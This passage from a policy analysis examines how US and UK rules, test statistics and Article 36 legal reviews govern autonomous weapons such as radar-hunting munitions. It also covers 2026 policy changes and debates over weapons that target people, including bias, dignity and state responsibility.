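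The rewrite also exempted networked weapons that defend a base from another location. Breaking Defense took this to mean that a weapon could still fire after losing contact with its supervisor. That reading goes further than the text, which still requires a design that lets operators intervene. The text does not specify what the weapon should do if the link fails.

Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. Like the radar hunters, they still need testing and a legal review.

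The first senior review comes before formal development, roughly when engineers have finished a preliminary design. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They review the design and plans to check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement, that the munitions will stay within a set time and area, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

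The directive does not cover research before that point. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, told them it excluded science and technology work. Engineers could therefore build and fly experimental radar-hunting weapons before any senior official had approved them.

During development, engineers verify that the weapon meets its specification and validate that it suits its purpose. Testers then try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. For the radar hunters, this would mean decoys, radars that switch off during the dive and many civilian transmitters. The directive also requires testers to attack the weapon's computers, look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly.

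The directive does not set a maximum error rate for weapons. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. A separate office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half in May 2025.

The second senior review comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. This includes a prototype that the Air Force sends to a war. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research on the review, and the reviewers, who earlier accepted plans, now need results. They check that tests have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings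 or data, and that lawyers have finished their review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. As worded, the waiver provision covers only the senior reviews. The duties to test a weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere in the directive and stay in force.

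When engineers change the weapon, they have to test it again and show that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The department prefers automated tools for this where they are feasible. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. Adding supply trucks to a target library of radars would surely require one, but adding radars one at a time probably would not, even though 50 such additions could together change the weapon a great deal.

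The department has revealed so little about the senior reviews that it is hard to say how much they have achieved. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. When campaigners asked in January 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons. In December 2023, Congress passed a law requiring the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive. A second law, passed a year later, requires annual reports to the committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees can question the department about these reports, but the public may never see them.

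### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI in general, from logistics software to weapons, and covers a system's whole life. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations, requires teams to assess ethical risks, and refers more serious cases to more senior people.

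The American and British rules would cover different weapons. A radar-hunting weapon that only compares signals with a fixed library falls under the American directive because it selects its own targets. But it might not count as AI, and then the British AI rules would not apply to it, though the ministry's ordinary safety rules and legal review still would. Software that only recommends targets would not need senior review in an American programme, but JSP 936 covers it if it uses AI.

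Britain also has a limit that the United States lacks. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Horowitz said in 2023 that the American directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The British phrase is vague enough to permit a great deal, and the same ministry interprets and applies it.

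### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Neither government's rules set a minimum number of tests, but testers can calculate one once somebody has chosen an acceptable error rate. Suppose they want to show that the munitions wrongly match fewer than one civilian object in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 0.1% and each trial were independent of the others, the chance of *n* error-free trials in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. When that chance has dropped to 5%, a weapon with that error rate would rarely pass, so testers who have seen no errors can claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995 error-free trials. Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answer.

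| Error rate the testers want to rule out | Trials needed if there are no errors | Trials needed if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A weapon that meets the standard can easily fail a test like this. If the munitions made one error in 2,000, half the permitted rate, they would complete 2,995 trials without an error only about 22% of the time. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a weapon several times better than the standard, or a longer test that allows a few errors.

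Testers can fly a receiver past civilian transmitters, or play recordings into the onboard computer in a laboratory, instead of launching 3,000 munitions. But the computer always produces the same output for the same signal, so playing one recording 3,000 times counts as a single trial.

The same problem can arise less obviously in a test with real boats. Suppose testers fly past ten models of boat radar 300 times each and record no errors. The test report would contain the same 3,000 clean results whether errors depend on small variations in each pass or on the radar model alone. In the first case, the testers have 3,000 trials and can claim an error rate below 0.1%. In the second, each model either always causes an error or never does, so they have only ten trials. Even if those ten were a random sample of the models in use, the testers could claim only that no more than about 26% of all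 models would cause errors.

The result also holds only for the conditions of the test. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and five enemy countermeasures make 100 combinations, and showing a rate below 0.1% in each would take about 300,000 clean trials. Testers reduce the number by using what they know about the machine. For example, the time of day does not alter the length of a radar pulse, so they need not repeat every trial at night. With a fixed library, engineers can also calculate which known civilian radars fall inside the matching threshold, which may reveal more than thousands of random passes. They cannot do the same for a camera trained to recognise trucks, so they depend much more on trials for such weapons.

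Simulated trials are cheap, but they are only as accurate as the simulated world. If the programmers forgot that harbour cranes reflect radar signals, those reflections would be missing from every simulated flight over the harbour, even if they ran a million.

Strictly, the trials also apply only to the software version tested. An air force that updated the munitions every month and repeated the trials after each update would need nearly 36,000 clean trials a year. Engineers can automatically rerun all the old recordings on the new version in much less time. This shows that an update has not broken anything the testers already knew to check, but not how the new version handles a signal that nobody has recorded.

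Testing is still useful despite numbers like these. A few dozen trials can expose a weapon that fails one time in ten, and a single clever trial, like the one with the Marines under a cardboard box, can uncover a weakness that thousands of routine trials would miss. But the numbers limit what a government can honestly claim. To judge a ministry's claim that a weapon almost never attacks the wrong thing, one would need to know how many different objects the ministry had tested it on, and where.

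### Legal review under Article 36

Lawyers also need the test results for their legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies equally to weapons bought from abroad.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds more than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, Turkey, India and Pakistan have not joined the protocol. The United States has nonetheless reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol, and Directive 3000.09 requires a review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Defense Department plans to buy or modify. Far fewer than 170 states are known to have a regular review procedure, so a government may be bound by the article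 without having anyone assigned to apply it.

In broad terms, American military lawyers ask whether a weapon's intended use would cause unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and whether any specific rule forbids it. The radar-hunting munitions carry an ordinary warhead and no treaty bans them, so the hard question is whether they are indiscriminate, which depends on whether a crew can direct them at military targets. A lawyer cannot answer this without knowing how often the munitions misidentify targets in the places where the air force expects to use them.

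Because the article refers to "some or all circumstances", lawyers can approve the munitions for the open sea and forbid their use near ports. This restriction works only if it reaches the people who write the orders. Otherwise, the crew might launch over a harbour, believing that lawyers have cleared the weapon. The review covers the normal use that a state expects, and a commander must still judge each particular attack.

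States designed this procedure for weapons that stay the same. A rifle is the same after ten years of service as when lawyers reviewed it, but the radar-hunting munitions may get a new target library every month. Lawyers would have little time for other work if they had to review every new entry, but without any review the munitions might eventually attack types of object that no lawyer had considered. The directive requires review of modifications but does not settle how large a change must be to need one.

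A sensible compromise would be for lawyers to approve limits on, for example, the types of target, the surroundings and the rate of false matches. Engineers could then update the software freely within those limits, but would have to seek approval again if tests showed that a new version exceeded them. This arrangement depends on honest and prompt retesting, and would fail for a weapon that kept learning during a mission.

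Governments rarely publish their reviews, and Article 36 does not require them to. A review may reveal a weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, as well as a manufacturer's trade secrets. It is also legal advice, and a ministry that published its lawyers' doubts would give evidence to anyone who later sued over a strike. Britain published a description of its process in 2016, but not its reviews of individual weapons.

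These are mostly good reasons for withholding details, but outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers saw adequate tests, attached any conditions or have ever rejected an autonomous weapon. The main weakness of the system is that the lawyers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon. That position is also a large part of the system's value, because it gives them access to far more information than an independent critic would get.

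### The Government Accountability Office's audit

The Government Accountability Office's survey of October 2026, which covered ten AI projects, is a rare outside check on what American programme staff do. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations, according to KJZZ. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, six principles from a 2021 memo that cover areas including oversight, testing and monitoring.

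It is not necessarily a bad sign that six officials found risks, since testing is meant to find them before deployment. The other four responses deserve a closer look. The answers about requirements are more worrying, because engineers build and test to the requirements. If these don't say that a system must report uncertainty, testers have no particular reason to check whether it does. Still, most of the officials reported at least first steps towards following the tenets. The ten projects also included tools for surveillance and decision-making, so the survey does not measure how well the department tests autonomous weapons.

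Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction, whereas Britain's JSP 936 is mandatory within the ministry. Directive 3000.09 is also binding, but it requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's wider strategy for responsible AI, which is unfinished. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

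The division responsible for responsible AI, which was supposed to finish this work, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. The auditors recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the vacancies. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported that the Pentagon agreed to both, but a week after publication the Pentagon had carried out neither.

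### The order to rewrite the directive

While the auditors were at work, President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to revise the directive itself within 90 days. His memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, was part of a wider order to speed up the military's use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked whether anyone had analysed the dangers of a hurried revision. He argued largely on military grounds, writing that weaker safeguards would put American troops at risk from their own weapons, and that if an accident killed civilians in an allied country, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there. An enemy who understood this might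 trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what protects civilians in host countries, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had anyone working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. When he spoke to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, the week after sending the letter, he had received no reply.

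Horowitz told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not especially concerned, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and had helped write a directive that could adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any policy in this field might be out of date within six months. In July, Just Security published an argument for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them. Such a revision need not weaken any of the tests.

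The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and in early December the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. The department may have completed a revision without publishing it. It did not publish the targeting doctrine that it revised in April, and the newest public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the revised directive is more likely to be late than secret. The department published both the 2012 and the 2023 versions and has to notify Congress of changes, so a secret revision would probably become known before long.

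### Ten days for a legal review

Meanwhile, on 28 September, Hegseth signed a Pentagon memo meant to get counter-drone equipment to troops sooner. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals before the remaining paperwork is finished.

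The memo also requires any official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrected memo also sends finished legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. According to its footnote, the changes removed references to another lawyer's post, so the ten-day target probably still applies.

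The memo matters for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 exempts some of them from senior review. A supervised weapon that protects a base by shooting down incoming drones, for example, usually needs no such review. The safety and legal reviews that the memo shortens are then most of the checks the weapon must pass before troops receive it.

Ten days may be enough to review a jammer much like one that lawyers have already cleared, but an interceptor that picks its own targets near a civilian airfield is harder to review. The ten days begin only when the lawyers have the information they need, so much depends on what counts as that information. If they can insist on trials with light aircraft and police drones in the sky, the deadline does little harm. If a manufacturer's brochure and a test in an empty desert are enough, they will be approving a weapon with an unknown error rate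 over the airfield. The rule that officials must use another service's existing test results carries a similar risk, because results from one base are useful at another only if the same sorts of things fly near both.

### Speed, testing and self-assessment

The military has a serious case for speed. Delay killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after their deaths. A base without a working defence against drones remains in danger while a review continues, and officials who think only about the risks of a new weapon tend to overlook that danger. Hegseth drew a much broader conclusion in January, when he said that for military AI the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a particular defence at a particular base, but treating it as a general rule means assuming the answer that testing is supposed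 to provide.

The pressure for speed will probably grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the new command to begin operating. The deadlines she reports concern a commander, career fields for robotics and new powers to buy equipment, but not a revised directive.

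Armed forces have their own strong reasons to test, since commanders cannot plan around a weapon whose error rate they do not know. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Better testing can also save time. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's test policies, and *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) presented them as a way to get weapons to troops sooner.

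Campaigners do not dispute that armies test their weapons, but they object that each army evaluates its own weapons in secret, under rules it can waive or withdraw. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint", because it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons as long as officials follow the procedure. Her description is accurate, and Horowitz said much the same about what the directive prohibits.

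The objection that the directive could be withdrawn became much more concrete in 2026, when a president could order a rewrite within 90 days. Additional Protocol I is harder to leave. A state must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it generally remains bound until the war is over. Congress could make the American rules harder to undo as well. The Senate's defence bill, which had not yet reached the floor in June, would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. A law could still allow waivers, but the Pentagon could not repeal it by itself.

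Secrecy is harder to remove, because full test results would help an enemy. But the Pentagon could safely publish much more than it does, including how many autonomous weapons go through senior review each year, how many the reviewers reject and how many receive a waiver. Those numbers would not help an enemy build a better decoy. The department disclosed the first of these figures in 2019, when it was zero.

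## Weapons that select people as targets

Suppose the air force replaced the radar receivers in its munitions with cameras and trained the software to recognise enemy soldiers. The box, the two hours and the test procedure could stay the same, but testers would struggle to say what counted as a correct match. Unlike an enemy air-defence radar, an enemy soldier may not be a lawful target even if the software identifies them correctly.

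### What a profile of a person leaves out

The law classifies people by their role and conduct, which can change during a weapon's flight, unlike the nature of a military radar. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief is helping the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. If he is stealing for personal gain, he remains protected, even though a camera would record the same thing in both cases. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must presume that someone is a civilian if there is doubt. An engineer would have to turn that presumption into a threshold, but the ICRC argues that nobody can reduce such judgements to numbers.

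Uniforms help identify lawful targets in a war between regular armies, although protected army medics wear them too. But a soldier in uniform also becomes protected when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. There is also no agreed signal for surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier might lie still, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get treatment.

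Human operators can sometimes recognize and accept a surrender even at a distance. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier used gestures to plead with the crew of a Ukrainian drone overhead. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines. Engineers might train a munition to spare anyone with raised hands, but enemy soldiers who learned of this could advance with their hands up.

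The problem grows with the number of civilians examined. In the earlier example, a false-match rate of 0.1% produced an average of 0.2 wrongful strikes because the box contained only 200 civilian transmitters. If the box contained 10,000 civilians and the munitions examined all of them, the same rate would produce ten false matches.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that using them in swarms might amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids. If the weapons could not recognise the wounded, later munitions would attack soldiers whom earlier ones had put out of action.

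### The proposed ban and the limit on objects

In August 2026, the ICRC proposed wording to the expert group for two new provisions. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words closely follow the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. States had first tried to make those mines safer with fences, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active. Most then decided this was not enough and banned mines triggered by people, while mines triggered by vehicles remained lawful.

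The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that troops use temporarily. A munition launched while the bus was carrying troops might find it after it had returned to its route, because its shape would be the same. Such objects are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A weapon that responds to the signature of a type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers might well attack families fleeing in similar trucks.

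The two provisions depend on each other. If only the ban on targeting people applied, an army could program its munitions to attack motorcycles, knowing that enemy soldiers ride them into battle, because the target profile would formally represent a machine. The limit on objects would rule this out, since an ordinary motorcycle is not military by nature. It would also prevent autonomous attacks on militarily useful targets, such as a hotel full of troops or a bridge that the enemy is about to cross, but armed forces could still attack both with weapons that people aim.

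The September 2026 elements appear to include neither a ban on targeting people nor a limit to military objects. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS asked states to restrict the weapons to "military objects", without the qualifier "by nature". Read literally, this would have excluded people as well as civilian buses, but it was only a recommendation, and it was dropped by July 2026. After the group adopted its report, the ICRC's delegate listed the ban on targeting people among the outstanding issues, according to the United Nations transcript. Nothing on the public record suggests that delegations restored the limit to objects. Stop Killer Robots wants governments to take up the ban once negotiations begin, so it does not require agreement on the ban before they start.

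### The argument from dignity

The legal case for a ban would weaken if engineers built software that recognised surrender as well as a good infantryman does. Some opponents would still object, because they think a machine should not choose which person to kill.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that anyone with authority to take a life has a duty to make an informed decision first, and cannot hand that duty to an automated process. He drew on the idea of due process, which requires that somebody has considered the case as well as that the result is correct. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument in a 2013 report, asking whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. In later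 papers he argued that these weapons reduce people to objects, since nobody considers whether this particular person has to die. A human soldier may still fire, but could also decide not to.

Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, replied in 2016 that other weapons treat their victims no better. He argued that someone killed by a shell suffers as much as someone killed by an autonomous drone, and that it is no more likely that anyone thought about them first. Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's revised directive to reporters, questioned the same argument in the journal *Daedalus* that year. He thought it might romanticise war, since soldiers have killed people they could not see for well over a century.

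A gun crew decides to fire at a particular trench at a particular moment, while the crew of the camera-guided munitions decides only that anyone of a certain appearance may die during the next two hours. This difference is real but one of degree, since an army that shells a crossroads at intervals through the night knows no more about who will be there. The dignity argument seems to condemn such shelling too, which its defenders might accept but few armed forces would.

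The objection that machines kill without thought also fits awkwardly with the line that the ICRC and campaigners want to draw between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects. A munition that attacks a radar usually kills the crew, and its targeting takes even less account of them than it would if it were looking for people. A defender could say that the wrong lies in reducing a person to a profile, not in killing without thought. That would explain the line, but the distinction might not matter to the crew.

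Amanda Sharkey, who reviewed this debate in 2019, advised against resting the case against autonomous weapons on dignity alone, partly because people mean different things by it. The dignity argument is weakest if these weapons would save many civilians, because anyone making it would then have to defend the extra deaths a ban would cause. It is much stronger if that benefit is doubtful.

### How bias could cost lives

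Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) asked governments to consider weapons aimed at people as a separate issue, partly because of concern about bias in algorithms. A system is biased in this sense if it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. In the example with 10,000 civilians, suppose 1,000 of them belong to a minority whose clothes and farm tools rarely appear in the training pictures. The false-match rate could be 0.05% for the majority and 0.55% for the minority. On average, the munitions would make 4.5 false matches among the majority and 5.5 among the minority. The overall rate is still 0.1%, so the test report would look the same, but a member of the minority would be 11 times as likely to be falsely matched as a member of the majority.

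Errors can come from how people label the training data as well as from skewed pictures. If analysts have habitually counted every man of fighting age as a militant, the software will learn to do so too. Someone with a prosthetic arm or a crutch may look unlike any civilian in the training data. Engineers can fix some of this with better data if they know which groups live where the army will fight.

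The best evidence comes from civilian face analysis. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap for Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters a great deal.

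These studies show that large differences can exist in software that performs well on average, but not how large they would be in a weapon. A weapon might analyse posture, clothing and equipment from 200 metres up without ever capturing an image of a face. Nobody appears to have published figures on these differences for a weapon in service.

People are biased too. In August 2021, an American drone crew and its commanders watched an aid worker in Kabul load containers of water into his car, mistook them for explosives, and killed him and nine members of his family. The Air Force's investigation found that confirmation bias contributed to the mistake. Software might have done better, but an army may copy the same faulty software into thousands of munitions, while one crew's bias affects only the strikes that crew carries out.

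The December 2025 draft asked states to prevent and mitigate unintended bias as much as possible. According to Acheson, some participants in the January consultation wanted a stronger link between bias and the principle of distinction. This would have made it clearer that bias is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the victims of a biased profile are mostly civilians whom the law already protects. In the United Nations transcript, Norway's delegate said that the adopted elements highlight the need to mitigate bias, while Mexico's delegate would have liked firmer provisions.

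### Lawful targets and sentry guns

Governments that oppose a ban point out that enemy combatants are lawful targets. An army may generally attack them while they sleep or retreat, and need not offer them a chance to surrender first. They argue that a machine that attacks only combatants does only what a soldier with a rifle could lawfully do. Existing law also forbids targeting anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as having surrendered or being too badly wounded to fight. A commander who expects the weapon to encounter such people therefore may not use it. On this view, a ban would add nothing where an attack is already unlawful and would prohibit some lawful attacks, such as one on an infantry company advancing across empty steppe.

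This is a serious argument, and an artillery shell cannot recognise a white flag either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two of the order to fire, while a munition that circles for two hours is still selecting targets after some soldiers have been wounded and others captured. The duty to recognise them is also hard to apply when no person is observing the target. It has to depend on what the crew could foresee at launch, and over a battlefield they can nearly always foresee that somebody will be wounded.

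Autonomy seems easier to justify for guarding a border or a base, because soldiers can fence off the ground and warn everyone to stay out. The South Korean company DoDAAM built a gun turret, the Super aEgis II, that could find people at long range and originally fire at them by itself. But buyers evidently wanted a person to control the firing. DoDAAM's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that every customer had asked for safeguards, so an operator now has to enter a password before the turret can fire.

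Speed matters less against people than against missiles. A person walking across 500 metres of open ground takes about six minutes, and a fast runner takes about two. The army can connect a fixed gun to its operator by cable, which an enemy cannot jam. If 200 soldiers charge at once, the operator cannot check each one but can mark the whole group. On the chair's reading of paragraph 25, a person has then chosen the target. An automatic mode would mainly help if the operator were dead or asleep.

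Even a fenced zone can contain someone who should not be shot. In October 2012, a North Korean soldier got through the border fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. The human sentries' failure to see him is an argument for better sensors, but an automatic gun might have killed him.

Some governments believe they need weapons that their victims trigger. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026. They judged that their soldiers might one day need such mines to slow an invasion. The same reasoning could apply to a drone that hunts infantry, and would probably be more persuasive because a drone can switch itself off when the battle ends. The US directive allows such weapons but does not exempt them from senior review.

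### Would autonomy reduce civilian harm?

The United States made the fullest official case for autonomy in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits, which it submitted to the expert group. The paper described five ways in which the technology could spare civilians:

- Munitions could destroy or disable themselves if they missed their target.
- Software could make commanders more aware of civilians nearby.
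- It could also estimate the effects of a strike more accurately.
- Weapons that identify and engage targets automatically could hit them more precisely.
- Robots could reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence, because nobody dies if a robot waits too long.

The list is sensible, but it is less relevant to weapons that select people than its title might suggest, because only the fourth benefit requires a machine to select the target. Self-destruct mechanisms are already common, software can inform a person who then makes the decision, and a remotely controlled robot can wait as long as an autonomous one. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would therefore keep most of these benefits.

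Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that machines might behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. The survey is good evidence that people often behave badly in war, but it does not show that machines would do better. A machine without emotions can still mistake a shovel for a rifle, and it would have no moral objection to an order to attack civilians, which some soldiers would refuse.

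The claim has remained popular. In 2019, states in the expert group agreed that they should consider how these technologies might help people comply with humanitarian law. Russia's delegate repeated the claim at the preparatory meeting in September 2026 but gave no figures, according to the United Nations transcript.

Misidentification is common enough that better recognition could save lives. Larry Lewis, who analysed civilian casualties for the US military, attributed to misidentification about half of the civilian casualty incidents caused by American forces in Afghanistan. Researchers could test whether autonomy would help by filming fighters, farmers with tools, wounded soldiers and people surrendering, then having trained operators and the software label the same clips under realistic time pressure. An independent body would need to keep the clips secret beforehand so that engineers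 could not train the software on them. The fairest comparison would include a third group of operators who can see the software's advice, because software that outperforms an unaided person might still do worse than the two working together.

Even if an autonomous weapon did well in such a test, it could still lead to more strikes on the wrong people, because a cheap and accurate weapon may be used more often. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and 4% hit the wrong person. If autonomous drones get 2% wrong but are so easy to launch that the army carries out 300 strikes, the number of wrongful strikes rises from four to six. To detect such a rise, governments would have to publish how many strikes they carried out and let outsiders check the results on the ground.

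Precision bombing in Iraq showed why official counts are not enough. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited almost 150 sites of coalition air strikes for the *New York Times* and reported in 2017 that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The weapons were accurate, but the intelligence about who was in the building was often wrong. An autonomous weapon would also rely on intelligence.

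No government appears to have published such a comparison for weapons that select people, so the claim remains a reasonable hypothesis. It is better supported for missile defences, where the target is easy to recognise and few civilians are nearby.

### Police forces and armed groups

If armies develop weapons that select people as targets, police forces may want them too. The ICRC considers that using them in law enforcement would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. In war, a combatant's status is often enough to justify an attack, but a police officer may generally kill only to stop an immediate threat to life. That decision depends on what the person is doing at that moment and whether the threat could be stopped without killing, neither of which can be determined from a stored description of a suspect.

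The armed robots police have used so far were remotely controlled. In 2016, officers in Dallas killed a gunman by sending a robot with an explosive charge to where he was hiding. An officer steered the robot and chose when to detonate the charge. An agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might not prevent police from using more autonomous robots, because the convention deals with armed conflict.

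The United Nations human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons, according to Anews. This is plausible, since Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Targeting software is also easier to copy than a missile, and groups willing to kill civilians do not need it to have a low error rate.

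A ban would not bind such groups in practice, and some could build a crude system from public software for recognising people. But it could stop armies from ordering these weapons in bulk, which would leave fewer to capture, buy or copy. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines is a mixed precedent. The ICRC says the number of victims has fallen greatly since then, but the mines have not disappeared.

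### Reported strikes on people

Anti-personnel mines, which explode under whoever steps on them, are in the broadest sense weapons that select people, and they have killed for generations. There is little evidence about more modern ones. The ICRC observed in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally targeted only objects, and its 2026 paper still describes this as typical practice. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances in conflict zones, but not widely.

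To show that an autonomous weapon had selected a person, investigators would need to establish that nobody had chosen the target and that the software was looking for people, both of which are hard to establish from wreckage. Whether the drones in Libya were operating autonomously is still disputed, and investigators thought the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had most likely aimed at propane tanks. Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of ten drones attacking Russian soldiers near Bakhmut comes closest to meeting both conditions, but it rests mainly on a developer's word.

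The ICRC says that the most successful prohibitions, such as those on blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets, came before armies had used the weapons, and it wants anti-personnel autonomous weapons banned before they are developed. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, somebody has already developed one, and governments would have to persuade armies to give up a weapon that has worked at least once.

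## Who is legally responsible for unlawful harm

If one of the radar-hunting munitions dives on a fishing boat and kills the three people aboard, their deaths do not prove that anyone broke the law, because some accidental harm to civilians is lawful. If the strike was unlawful, the state that launched the munition, the people who planned or ordered the attack, their superiors or the manufacturer could be responsible, each under a different legal test.

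### The state

A state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this test in 2001. Attribution is rarely a problem in war, because the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I repeats the rule. An air force crew had launched the munition, so the government could hardly plead that the weapon had acted by itself. The expert group accepted in 2022 that a state is responsible for its unlawful acts involving autonomous weapons, as it is for any other unlawful act.

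A breach is harder to establish because many of the rules on attacks require care rather than a correct result, although nobody has to prove that the government meant to hit the boat. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and a state that tested its munitions properly and chose the area sensibly may have done that. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the ban on attacking civilians when its forces attack a civilian object by mistake. Some think an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, while others think any such attack is. The disagreement matters more for a weapon with a measured error rate, since its owner expects some mistakes from the start.

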